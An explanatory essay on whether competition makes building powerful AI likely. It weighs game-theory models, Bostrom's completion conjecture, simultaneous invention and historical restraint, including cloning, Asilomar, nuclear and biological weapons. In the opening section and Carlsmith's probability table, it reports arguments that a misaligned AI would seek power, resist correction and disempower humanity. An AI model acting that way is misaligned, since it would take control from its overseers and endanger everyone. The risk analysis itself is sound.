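# Does competition make it likely that powerful AI will be built if it can be?

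## What exactly is being claimed?

The inevitability claim is that if powerful AI is feasible, competition will lead someone to build it regardless of safety concerns. Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, including AI research. It is feasible once at least one actor has, or could soon get, the knowledge, money and hardware to build it. Some people offer the claim as a forecast, and others as a reason to build powerful AI first. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) treats it as a narrative that technology leaders push, together with the idea that only they can keep everyone safe. One of those leaders, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, urged his industry in autumn 2026 to rethink the assumption that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every domain) is inevitable, according to Common Dreams'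 *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The systems in question are models, which are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer finds good values for these numbers in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers a little at a time. The chips, their data centres and the electricity they use are together called compute. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the frontier developers, the companies that train such models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi also train strong models. Some developers keep their parameters secret and sell access. Others publish them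 as open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and modify and which nobody can withdraw.

*The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, says the leading companies' stated goal is AI that can do anything a human can. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well, and whose objective differs from what its makers intended, would have a reason to gain power and resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people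 cleaning it up. Some of the worry comes from inside the companies. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

### Several claims under one name

Two people who both say that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does may still disagree about a good deal.

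People may disagree about the time frame. The claim that someone will *ever* build it has no deadline, so no observation could refute it while people remain able to build it. Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a claim of this kind about all technology. The claim that someone will build it *soon* needs a date. Carlsmith chose 2070 because many of his readers could expect to live until then. MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. A moratorium that held for thirty years would refute the claim that someone will build it soon, but not the claim that someone will ever build it.

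People who say that competition makes powerful AI likely may have different builders in mind. The claim that *someone* will build it is much weaker than the claim that the *present leaders* will. If a government shut down every frontier developer on its territory, a foreign laboratory could still finish the work. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to take part. Explaining his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that he felt worse about the AI landscape without Anthropic than with it. That comparison assumes that the other developers would carry on.

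Another question is whether powerful AI will be safe when it is built. Someone might build it only after solving the safety problems, or might build it *without adequate safety*. Danger alone does not show that people will use a technology dangerously. Carlsmith uses aviation as an example. If nobody could make planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep crashing. The inevitability claim, as worded at the outset, is that safety concerns will not prevent powerful AI from being built. It does not specify a date, a builder, or whether the builder will have met those concerns by then.

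In each pair, the stronger claim implies the weaker one. Evidence that today's leaders are slowing down, such as the pauses some companies announced in 2026, bears directly on whether powerful AI will be built soon and whether the present leaders will build it, but much less on whether anyone ever will. The word "inevitable" is stronger than most uses of the claim require. A 90 per cent chance would be enough to justify most of what people do because they believe the claim, so the useful question is how likely powerful AI is to be built.

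### Four premises

The reasoning behind every version has the same skeleton:

1. Some actor is able to build powerful AI.
2. That actor has a strong enough incentive to build it.
3. Nothing stops it.
4. All this stays true for as long as the technology is feasible.

"Strong enough" in the second premise means that the actor expects the gains to outweigh the downsides, including any danger to itself. Competition matters mainly to this premise, because an actor stands to lose more by waiting when a rival is making progress. The third premise concerns outside obstacles, such as laws, treaties, withheld chips and sabotage. What the premises must establish depends on the version of the claim. For "soon", the fourth premise has to hold only until the chosen date. For "the present leaders", the first three have to be true of those companies in particular. For "without adequate safety", the incentive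 has to be strong enough before the safety work is finished.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but it makes the argument asymmetric, because one actor's success is enough for powerful AI to be built. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a question on the web forum LessWrong, Amy asked why people could not simply decide against building such systems. One reply was that everyone who can build one, and otherwise would, must either choose not to or be prevented from doing so. That would have to hold year after year, and Carlsmith expects the number of capable actors to grow unless somebody works to prevent it.

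Whether actors decide separately or together can greatly change the chance that powerful AI gets built. Suppose, for illustration, that five actors could build it, that each has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead in any year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that none has done so after ten years is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 per cent. If one agreement instead binds all five, and has the same 5 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, the chance that it survives the decade is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

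The condition for restraint is stricter over an unlimited time. If the yearly chance that someone builds powerful AI never drops below some fixed level above zero, the chance that no one ever builds it is zero. Permanent restraint has a nonzero chance only if the yearly chances shrink quickly enough that their sum over all future years is finite. A defender of the "ever" version therefore needs only a small persistent risk. An opponent has to describe a world in which restraint becomes more secure over time or the technology stops being feasible.

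### The claim inside an argument about risk

An AI system can't do harm unless someone builds it, so arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe usually include some version of the inevitability claim. Carlsmith's report is a good example because he wrote out every step of his argument and gave each a probability. The report is about what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or hacking; make and carry out plans; and have an accurate picture of what gaining power over people would bring them.

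Carlsmith published the numbers in 2021. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, and he reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
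|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5% |
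| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The second row is the incentive premise. Carlsmith multiplies his figures together, so halving this one from 80 to 40 per cent would halve his total from 5 per cent to about 2.5. The superforecasters thought strong incentives more likely than he did. Their total is much lower because of the last three rows, where they doubted that the damage would happen, that it would spread so far, or that the outcome would count as an existential catastrophe.

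The 20 per cent chance Carlsmith gives to his premise being false has little to do with restraint. It mainly reflects the possibility that combining planning with strategic awareness turns out not to be very useful, so that specialised systems do the work without amounting to an APS system, even taken together. People might well have built powerful AI in the broader sense in that case, so his 80 per cent is not the probability that someone builds powerful AI once it is feasible. Splitting up the work does not by itself make the premise false. Carlsmith imagines a company automating its chief executive's long-term planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings and a third that judges whether a plan is legal. None of the three is an APS system, but he holds that the combination plans and is strategically aware.

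Carlsmith also uses "incentives" more broadly than people usually do. In his example, if people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, the demand may be for the work that AI systems do, and the systems may have dangerous properties because the available techniques produce them. He notes that strong incentives are not strictly necessary, since somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity.

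Carlsmith mostly assumes the inevitability claim itself in the report. Near the end he says he has been assuming that at least some people will "barrel ahead anyway". In a note of May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but gave no new figures for the separate premises, so 80 per cent remains his only published figure for incentives in the report. The superforecasters' answers changed his view only somewhat. He also does not regard barrelling ahead as fixed. By 2025 he was describing "capability restraint", ranging from slowing frontier development to halting it indefinitely, as extremely important, and he later devoted an essay to it, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

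### The vocabulary of games

Carlsmith describes competition as a loop. A developer with a secure lead might spend more time on safety. If its lead is shaky, it accepts more risk to keep it, its rivals accept more risk to catch up, and that puts more pressure on the first developer. He adds that such loops can occur but don't always. Drug companies, for example, compete hard to be first, but regulation and legal liability may keep them from abandoning safety. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has exact terms for distinguishing competition that creates such a loop from competition that doesn't.

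A *best reply* is the choice that serves someone best given what the others are doing. When everyone else has taken the motorway, the best reply may be the back road. An *equilibrium* is a situation where everyone is making a best reply, so nobody can gain by changing their choice alone. An equilibrium can still leave everyone worse off than they could be. If the whole crowd at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage, so everyone keeps standing, even though they would see just as well and be more comfortable if they all sat.

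In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where neither defects to the one where both do. For example, two shopkeepers on the same street might be deciding whether to open on Sundays. Each does better by opening, because it wins customers if the other stays shut and avoids losing them if the other opens. So both open, and they lose their day off for the same trade they would have had anyway.

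A *coordination game* looks similar from the outside. Suppose two colleagues both want to go home at five, but neither wants to leave first. Each is glad to go if the other goes, and otherwise stays. Leaving together and staying together are both equilibria, though both colleagues prefer the first, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. For this reason the game is also called a "trust dilemma" (some writers say "stag hunt").

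The table ranks the outcomes for one player, with 4 as the best. Restraint means staying shut or going home.

| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma (shops) | Coordination game (colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3 | 4 |
| I go ahead alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both go ahead | 2 | 2 |
| I show restraint alone | 1 | 1 |

Only the top two numbers have changed places. The outcome depends on whether a player would rather go ahead alone or have both hold back. For AI, it depends on whether a developer would rather win the race or have no race.

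An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls partly on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose someone's wood stove gives them warmth worth 10, while its smoke does 30 worth of harm to the street, including 3 to the owner. The owner lights it because 10 is more than 3, although the street as a whole loses 20. In general, an actor goes ahead when its benefit exceeds its own share of the harm, but the group is better off only if the benefit exceeds the total harm. Carlsmith compares AI to carbon emissions in this respect, but notes that a developer that loses control of a powerful system could be among the first to suffer, whereas an emitter hardly feels its own contribution to climate change. That ought to make developers more careful than polluters. But he argues that even if any single decision to deploy adds only a little to the danger, as it may, many such decisions by many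 actors can still add up to a catastrophe.

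## Does technology that can be built always get built?

The claim that powerful AI is inevitable is often a special case of a broader belief that people eventually build whatever they can. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) worded this belief carefully as the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

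Bostrom sets no date in the conjecture, so a capability that takes ten thousand years to arrive would still fit it. He doesn't specify who will build it either, and he leaves room for a lot of luck. He allows that in a re-run of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all. The conjecture doesn't apply if research effectively stops, whether because civilisation collapses or because everyone gives it up. Bostrom also points out that having a capability does not mean using it. People often drop limits like these when they retell the idea. In EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the conjecture covers every technological capability that physics allows, whereas Bostrom wrote only of important basic ones.

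Bostrom explains why he finds the idea plausible by comparing research effort to sand poured into a box that represents the space of possible capabilities. Where you pour determines which piles grow first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025 that researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before those ideas had much effect, because computing cost too much. He argued that once computing was cheap, any PhD student could experiment, so a breakthrough was unlikely to come much later than it did.

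The sand argument applies better to technologies that people neglect than to ones they prohibit. Whether a law against building powerful AI holds depends on whether people can keep enforcing it as getting around it takes less effort. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture would be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though research continued. A permanent and successful ban on powerful AI would be such a case.

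Bostrom doubts that humanity could stick to a decision to forgo technologies that would radically change the human condition. He asks what would make enough people unwilling to develop them, how the decision could bind every country and underground movement, and how it could survive for tens of thousands of years. He adds that the means of enforcement, such as global surveillance or control over people's motives, might change the human condition just as radically. These difficulties are serious, but Bostrom raises them against a very demanding proposal, a permanent halt to every technology that could bring about such a change, including biotechnology and nanotechnology. Holding back one technology for thirty years would still require finding the will and binding other countries, but the decision wouldn't have to last for millennia.

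### Competition as a filter

Dafoe's theory explains why people would want a given technology, which Bostrom's conjecture does not, and competition is central to the explanation. Historians who reject the idea that technology drives history often say that a new technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

When a new technology appears, every group is free to ignore it. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage in wealth or weapons, that group puts pressure on the others through trade, war or the possibility of war. The others either adopt the technology too or lose their resources to the group that did. In the end only adopters are left, although nobody forced the first group to adopt it and perhaps nobody wanted the result. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had proposed much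 the same process, except that better technology only raises the chance that a state or culture survives its conflicts, so a society might survive without the technology or fall despite having it.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. By his account, the regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the skill. This arrangement lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon against the shore, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

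The example also shows that the mechanism needs strong competition to work. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could refuse guns for so long partly because it was an island and hard to invade. A people on the Asian steppe would not have had that freedom. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era, but he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still motivates governments.

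The advantage also has to be large. Dafoe takes an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. For decades, Britain accepted the modest disadvantage of keeping small local power stations, which suited its taste for local democracy. It moved towards a national grid when the Second World War made the extra cost excessive.

The pressure to build a technology also depends on how quickly latecomers can copy it. Countries can safely wait if they can catch up fast, as Japan did when it modernised within decades of Perry's visit, but waiting may be ruinous if they can't. Powerful AI could do AI research, so its first owner might use it to build a better system before anyone else had the original. That outcome is uncertain, but people who expect it will feel far more pressure than the shoguns did.

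The theory explains how a technology spreads once somebody is using it, but the claim that powerful AI is inevitable is about the first builder. Dafoe fills much of this gap with the idea of vicarious selection. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building plane after plane to see which ones crash. Similarly, a company or a government can imagine being outcompeted and act before it happens. The pressure to build then comes from a forecast about rivals, which can be wrong.

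Selection also favours only what helps the adopter. If powerful AI led to a catastrophe that ruined everyone, its builder would gain no lasting advantage. Dafoe's doctoral thesis allows for this by placing environmental selection above military and economic selection. A civilisation may beat all its rivals and then fail because its way of life can't be sustained. But this offers little protection against a worldwide AI catastrophe, because selection works by removing failures while others carry on, and there would be no others left.

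### What simultaneous invention shows

Even without a race between states, the first builder of a technology may be easy to replace. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. In a famous case, Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray, according to a passage by Brian Potter reprinted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

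The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) goes further, arguing that if technology converges as biological evolution does, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. He concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof would require running history more than once. Two historians of the light bulb, whom he cites in support, counted 23 people who had invented one before Edison.

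A list of independent discoveries, however long, doesn't show how common they are, so Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that count the duplicates among all the ideas in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5 per cent of projects would eventually be beaten. Hill and Stein found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins in the database where structural biologists deposit their models. The figure seems to be far lower for American patents, around 0.02 per cent, judging by how often the patent office had to decide which of two applicants invented something first.

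Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance of someone else publishing an ordinary idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

The First World War and the Cold War both cut scientists off from one another, creating conditions close to those of Kelly's experiment. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the two sides' publications drifted further apart in topic each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematics diverged. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem and found, when contact resumed, that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on problems like it.

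Clancy finds, however, that independent discovery is relatively common when people know in advance that an idea will be big, and hardly any goal in the history of technology has had as many well-funded teams openly pursuing it as powerful AI. The low average rates of independent discovery are therefore little reason to think that powerful AI depends on one laboratory, though they are a better reason to doubt that every important step towards it will come on schedule. A technology can be possible for decades before anyone makes it. Potter, writing on (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose ingredients were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

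This doesn't rule out a collective choice to do without the telephone. Bell and Gray worked under the same patent law, and whichever of them won stood to make a fortune. If either man had died in 1875, the other would have been there to take his place, but a US ban on telephones that year would have stopped both. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that technology survives accidents to individuals, because such accidents strike people separately. It is much weaker evidence that technology survives laws and treaties, which can bind all the inventors at once.

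### Choice, and the things nobody built

Many historians and sociologists of technology would object to the whole discussion so far. Writers of the 1960s to the 1980s, such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, treated technology as a force with its own momentum. The next generation studied how particular machines were developed and found people with interests and ideas arguing over what to make, and many dead ends, rather than any such force. Nothing had determined in advance that the bicycle would look as it does. Adherents of this view, called social constructivism, have argued that AI need not take any particular form, and that talking as if it must takes away citizens' power to imagine alternatives.

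Dafoe thinks that the two camps are mostly looking at different scales. He imagines wave scientists, some of whom explain ripples by the wind and others by thrown stones. Both groups laugh at a colleague who claims that the Moon moves the sea, though all of them are right about something. Military competition is ever-present over centuries but rare in any given week, so a historian who follows one workshop for a few years will seldom see it at work.

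The constructivists' evidence is strongest on the form a technology takes. The bicycle could have looked different, but people might still have built some kind of bicycle in every version of history. The case studies are therefore better evidence about whether developers will build AI safely, or as narrow tools rather than general agents, than about whether they will build it at all.

Another objection is that the word "eventually" sets no deadline, so no observation could refute Bostrom's conjecture, although he is right that it could be false and is therefore not a tautology. The claim that someone will ever build powerful AI has the same problem. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) thinks that people exploit this. They argue that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in a million years, which may be true, and conclude that we may as well build superintelligence today.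 He compares this to reasoning that since I will die someday, I may as well die now. He proposes attaching a number of years to "inevitable", as in "5-inevitable" or "10-inevitable", so that people can debate a definite claim.

The historical record is also biased towards technologies that were built, and this bias is hard to correct. A successful invention leaves patents, factories and museum pieces, while an idea that people dropped early may leave only a memo, or nothing. If people could have built a hundred technologies and built ninety, a historian who starts from the things that exist will find ninety feasible technologies, all of them built. The Americans learned which mathematics they had missed only because the Soviets had done it, and humanity has no second civilisation to compare itself with. Counting the known cases of restraint helps, but a technology may be absent because it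 was never worth much rather than because people held it back. So the fact that most of the technologies we can name exist is poor evidence about what happens to a dangerous one.

### A forecast that helps to make itself true

Dafoe's vicarious selection works through people's expectations, so a belief that everyone will build powerful AI can be one reason they do. Borretti describes an executive who thinks that superintelligence is inevitable and close, and concludes that his company must build it first and build it right, whatever has gone wrong with its systems so far. A national security official with the same belief sees a race against China. Rivals observe how each of them acts and take it as proof that the race is on. In past weapons races, states sometimes armed against programmes that were smaller than they feared.

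How much the belief matters depends on which game the developers are in. Suppose, for illustration, that the ranks in the previous section's table are payoffs, and that *p* is the chance that the other side holds back. In the coordination game, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. If two developers each think the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back, both hold back. If an influential forecast lowers that figure to 40 per cent, both build, and the forecast comes true only because they believed it.

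In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives an expected payoff of 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for going ahead. Going ahead is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so being more hopeful that the other side will hold back doesn't change the best choice. In that case, it is a mistake to say that inevitability is only a story people tell themselves, because the money and the military advantage would still be there if everyone stopped talking about a race.

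Borretti believes the incentives are largely an illusion too. He argues that people would lose control of a superintelligence, so its builder would not get the wealth it created, and that China can work this out as well as the West can. If he is right, both sides prefer mutual restraint, and the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. But a developer that puts the danger at 2 per cent and the prize at trillions of dollars will not prefer restraint. Telling that developer that its rivals would stop if it did could even make building more attractive, since it would have the prize to itself.

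Even when developers face a prisoner's dilemma, the belief that a technology is inevitable can do harm by influencing people outside the dilemma. Dotson (2015) writes about how citizens come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and about the antidemocratic slant of that thinking. Dafoe answers such worries by saying that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will waste effort on changes the system resists. That is reasonable advice, but what they can change depends partly on what the public believes. A law with heavy penalties would change the payoffs for every developer it covered, but legislators who think the matter is already settled have little reason to pass one.

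## Which valuable technologies have been held back, and why?

Most ideas for technologies are never realized, and usually nobody minds. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many of those not pursued are worthless, and she thinks dangerous AI may be too. If our best understanding is that some kind of AI would ruin whoever built it, nobody has an economic incentive to build it, though someone might still do so by mistake.

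Grace's more useful examples are technologies that she guesses had substantial economic value, but that worries about safety or ethics drastically slowed. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Nobody had decided against developing penicillin, however, and once the war made it urgent, governments were mass-producing it within about five years.

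*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, uses a stricter test. It collects cases where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect that actor. The three cases the group has investigated are geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that doing without such trials for COVID-19 led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

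The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a much longer list of about 160 candidates. In his Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), he points out that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, and a Soviet committee rejected a plan for a national computer network. The cases on a list this long need to be checked one by one. Electric cars lost out to petrol cars a century ago partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

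### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997, researchers in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. Dolly made human reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with nearly the same genes as an existing person, look possible. The people who wanted it were mostly infertile couples, bereaved parents and a few publicity-seeking doctors. Nobody has a good estimate of what it would be worth, but companies charge tens of thousands of dollars to clone pets, so a human cloning business would probably be viable.

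Results in animals were discouraging for human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died before birth or soon after. Dozens of countries outlawed cloning people. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and the United States still has no federal statute against cloning a baby. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed to have cloned a baby but never produced evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so it is hard to argue that cloning can't work in primates. Even so, restraint has lasted almost thirty years without a binding global treaty, and no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed.

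Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, has a stronger medical case but a worse record. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), the law in 70 countries treats the procedure as too dangerous.

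The demand comes from families like the one in NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The wife carries a mutation that can lead to bowel cancer, and after several rounds of IVF the couple had found only one embryo without it, which they lost to a miscarriage. They gave three affected embryos to Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that is testing gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Most couples who carry such a mutation can pick an unaffected embryo instead, so the strictly medical market is small. Editing for height or intelligence might be worth far more, and some critics suspect that it is the industry's main goal. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, denies that it is her company's goal.

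So far, investment has been modest and the companies fragile. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, has raised about $30 million, and Business Standard (2025) reported that it was looking at the United Arab Emirates because American law bans embryo editing. Two others, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, soon closed, citing money trouble and internal conflict, according to a report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes how Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin after that company closed. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering such experiments. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules.

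Since He's experiment, no one else is known to have produced an edited baby. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued genetic modification of people, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. But a government that edited embryos for intelligence would wait twenty years or more for the first of the resulting children to start work, and few governments feel competitive pressure over that long a period.

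### A pause by the people who wanted the technology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. This technique, recombinant DNA, was enormously valuable. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as moving genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, because the bacteria used were related to ones that live in the human gut. The scientists who stopped were among those with the most to gain from the technique. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few experiments altogether. The following year the US National Institutes of Health based conditions for its grants on these rules.

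A San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene broke the rules by using a piece of bacterial DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it, then destroyed the results and started again. The young company Genentech and its partners avoided the rules, which didn't cover synthetic DNA, by building their insulin gene chemically. They had bacteria making human insulin by 1978.

The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the Institutes began relaxing the strictest rules within a few years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. Asilomar succeeded if the aim was to take precautions before going ahead. But the scientists never tried to give up the research permanently, so Asilomar is not evidence that scientists can permanently give up something lucrative.

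### Nuclear weapons

Hardly any technology has offered a state more military advantage than the atomic bomb. The United States began building it in the Second World War partly because it feared that Germany would build one first, though the German effort was far behind. In 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were four at the time, and today there are nine. States have started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb.

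Governments gave up on nuclear weapons for different reasons. Sweden worked on a bomb for years before deciding that it would be costly and might not make the country safer. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy pressure from the United States, which protected them. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them, and is the only state to have given up a nuclear arsenal it built itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them and would accept inspections, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

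Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the uranium and plutonium that a state declares, monitor it with seals and cameras, and check later that none is missing. This works well for declared material. But Iraq hid much of its weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when they had far more intrusive powers. The agency later drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the government had not told the truth about its plutonium. Other countries then tried sanctions and negotiation, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Israel, India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so its full inspections never applied to them.

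Nuclear nonproliferation is the strongest evidence that states can forgo a weapon of great military value. It is also the case where it matters most whether the inevitability claim is about a technology's first appearance or its spread. Restraint limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but it didn't prevent the first bomb or the eight later arsenals that exist today. Nine nuclear states are far better than twenty, because the danger grows with the number of states that can start a nuclear war. If a single powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe, a similar record with AI would be a failure. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* similarly argues that someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two nuclear power stations are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everybody.

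### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers saw little use for such weapons in a country that had nuclear ones, and they worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poorer enemies more than it helped the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which nearly every state has joined, banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. The convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add a system of checks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

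The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records, yet it went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

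Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, neither side could prove that they weren't, and weapons work was easy to hide because vaccine makers use much of the same equipment. The convention still did some good, since the American programme ended and no government now claims a right to these weapons. But for close to two decades the Soviet Union violated a ban it had helped to write, and the United States could not establish the extent of the violations.

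### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, a return of at least a hundred to one. A single large country would gain far less, about $10 billion a year after costs. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company that paid for geoengineering would barely break even and would risk a backlash.

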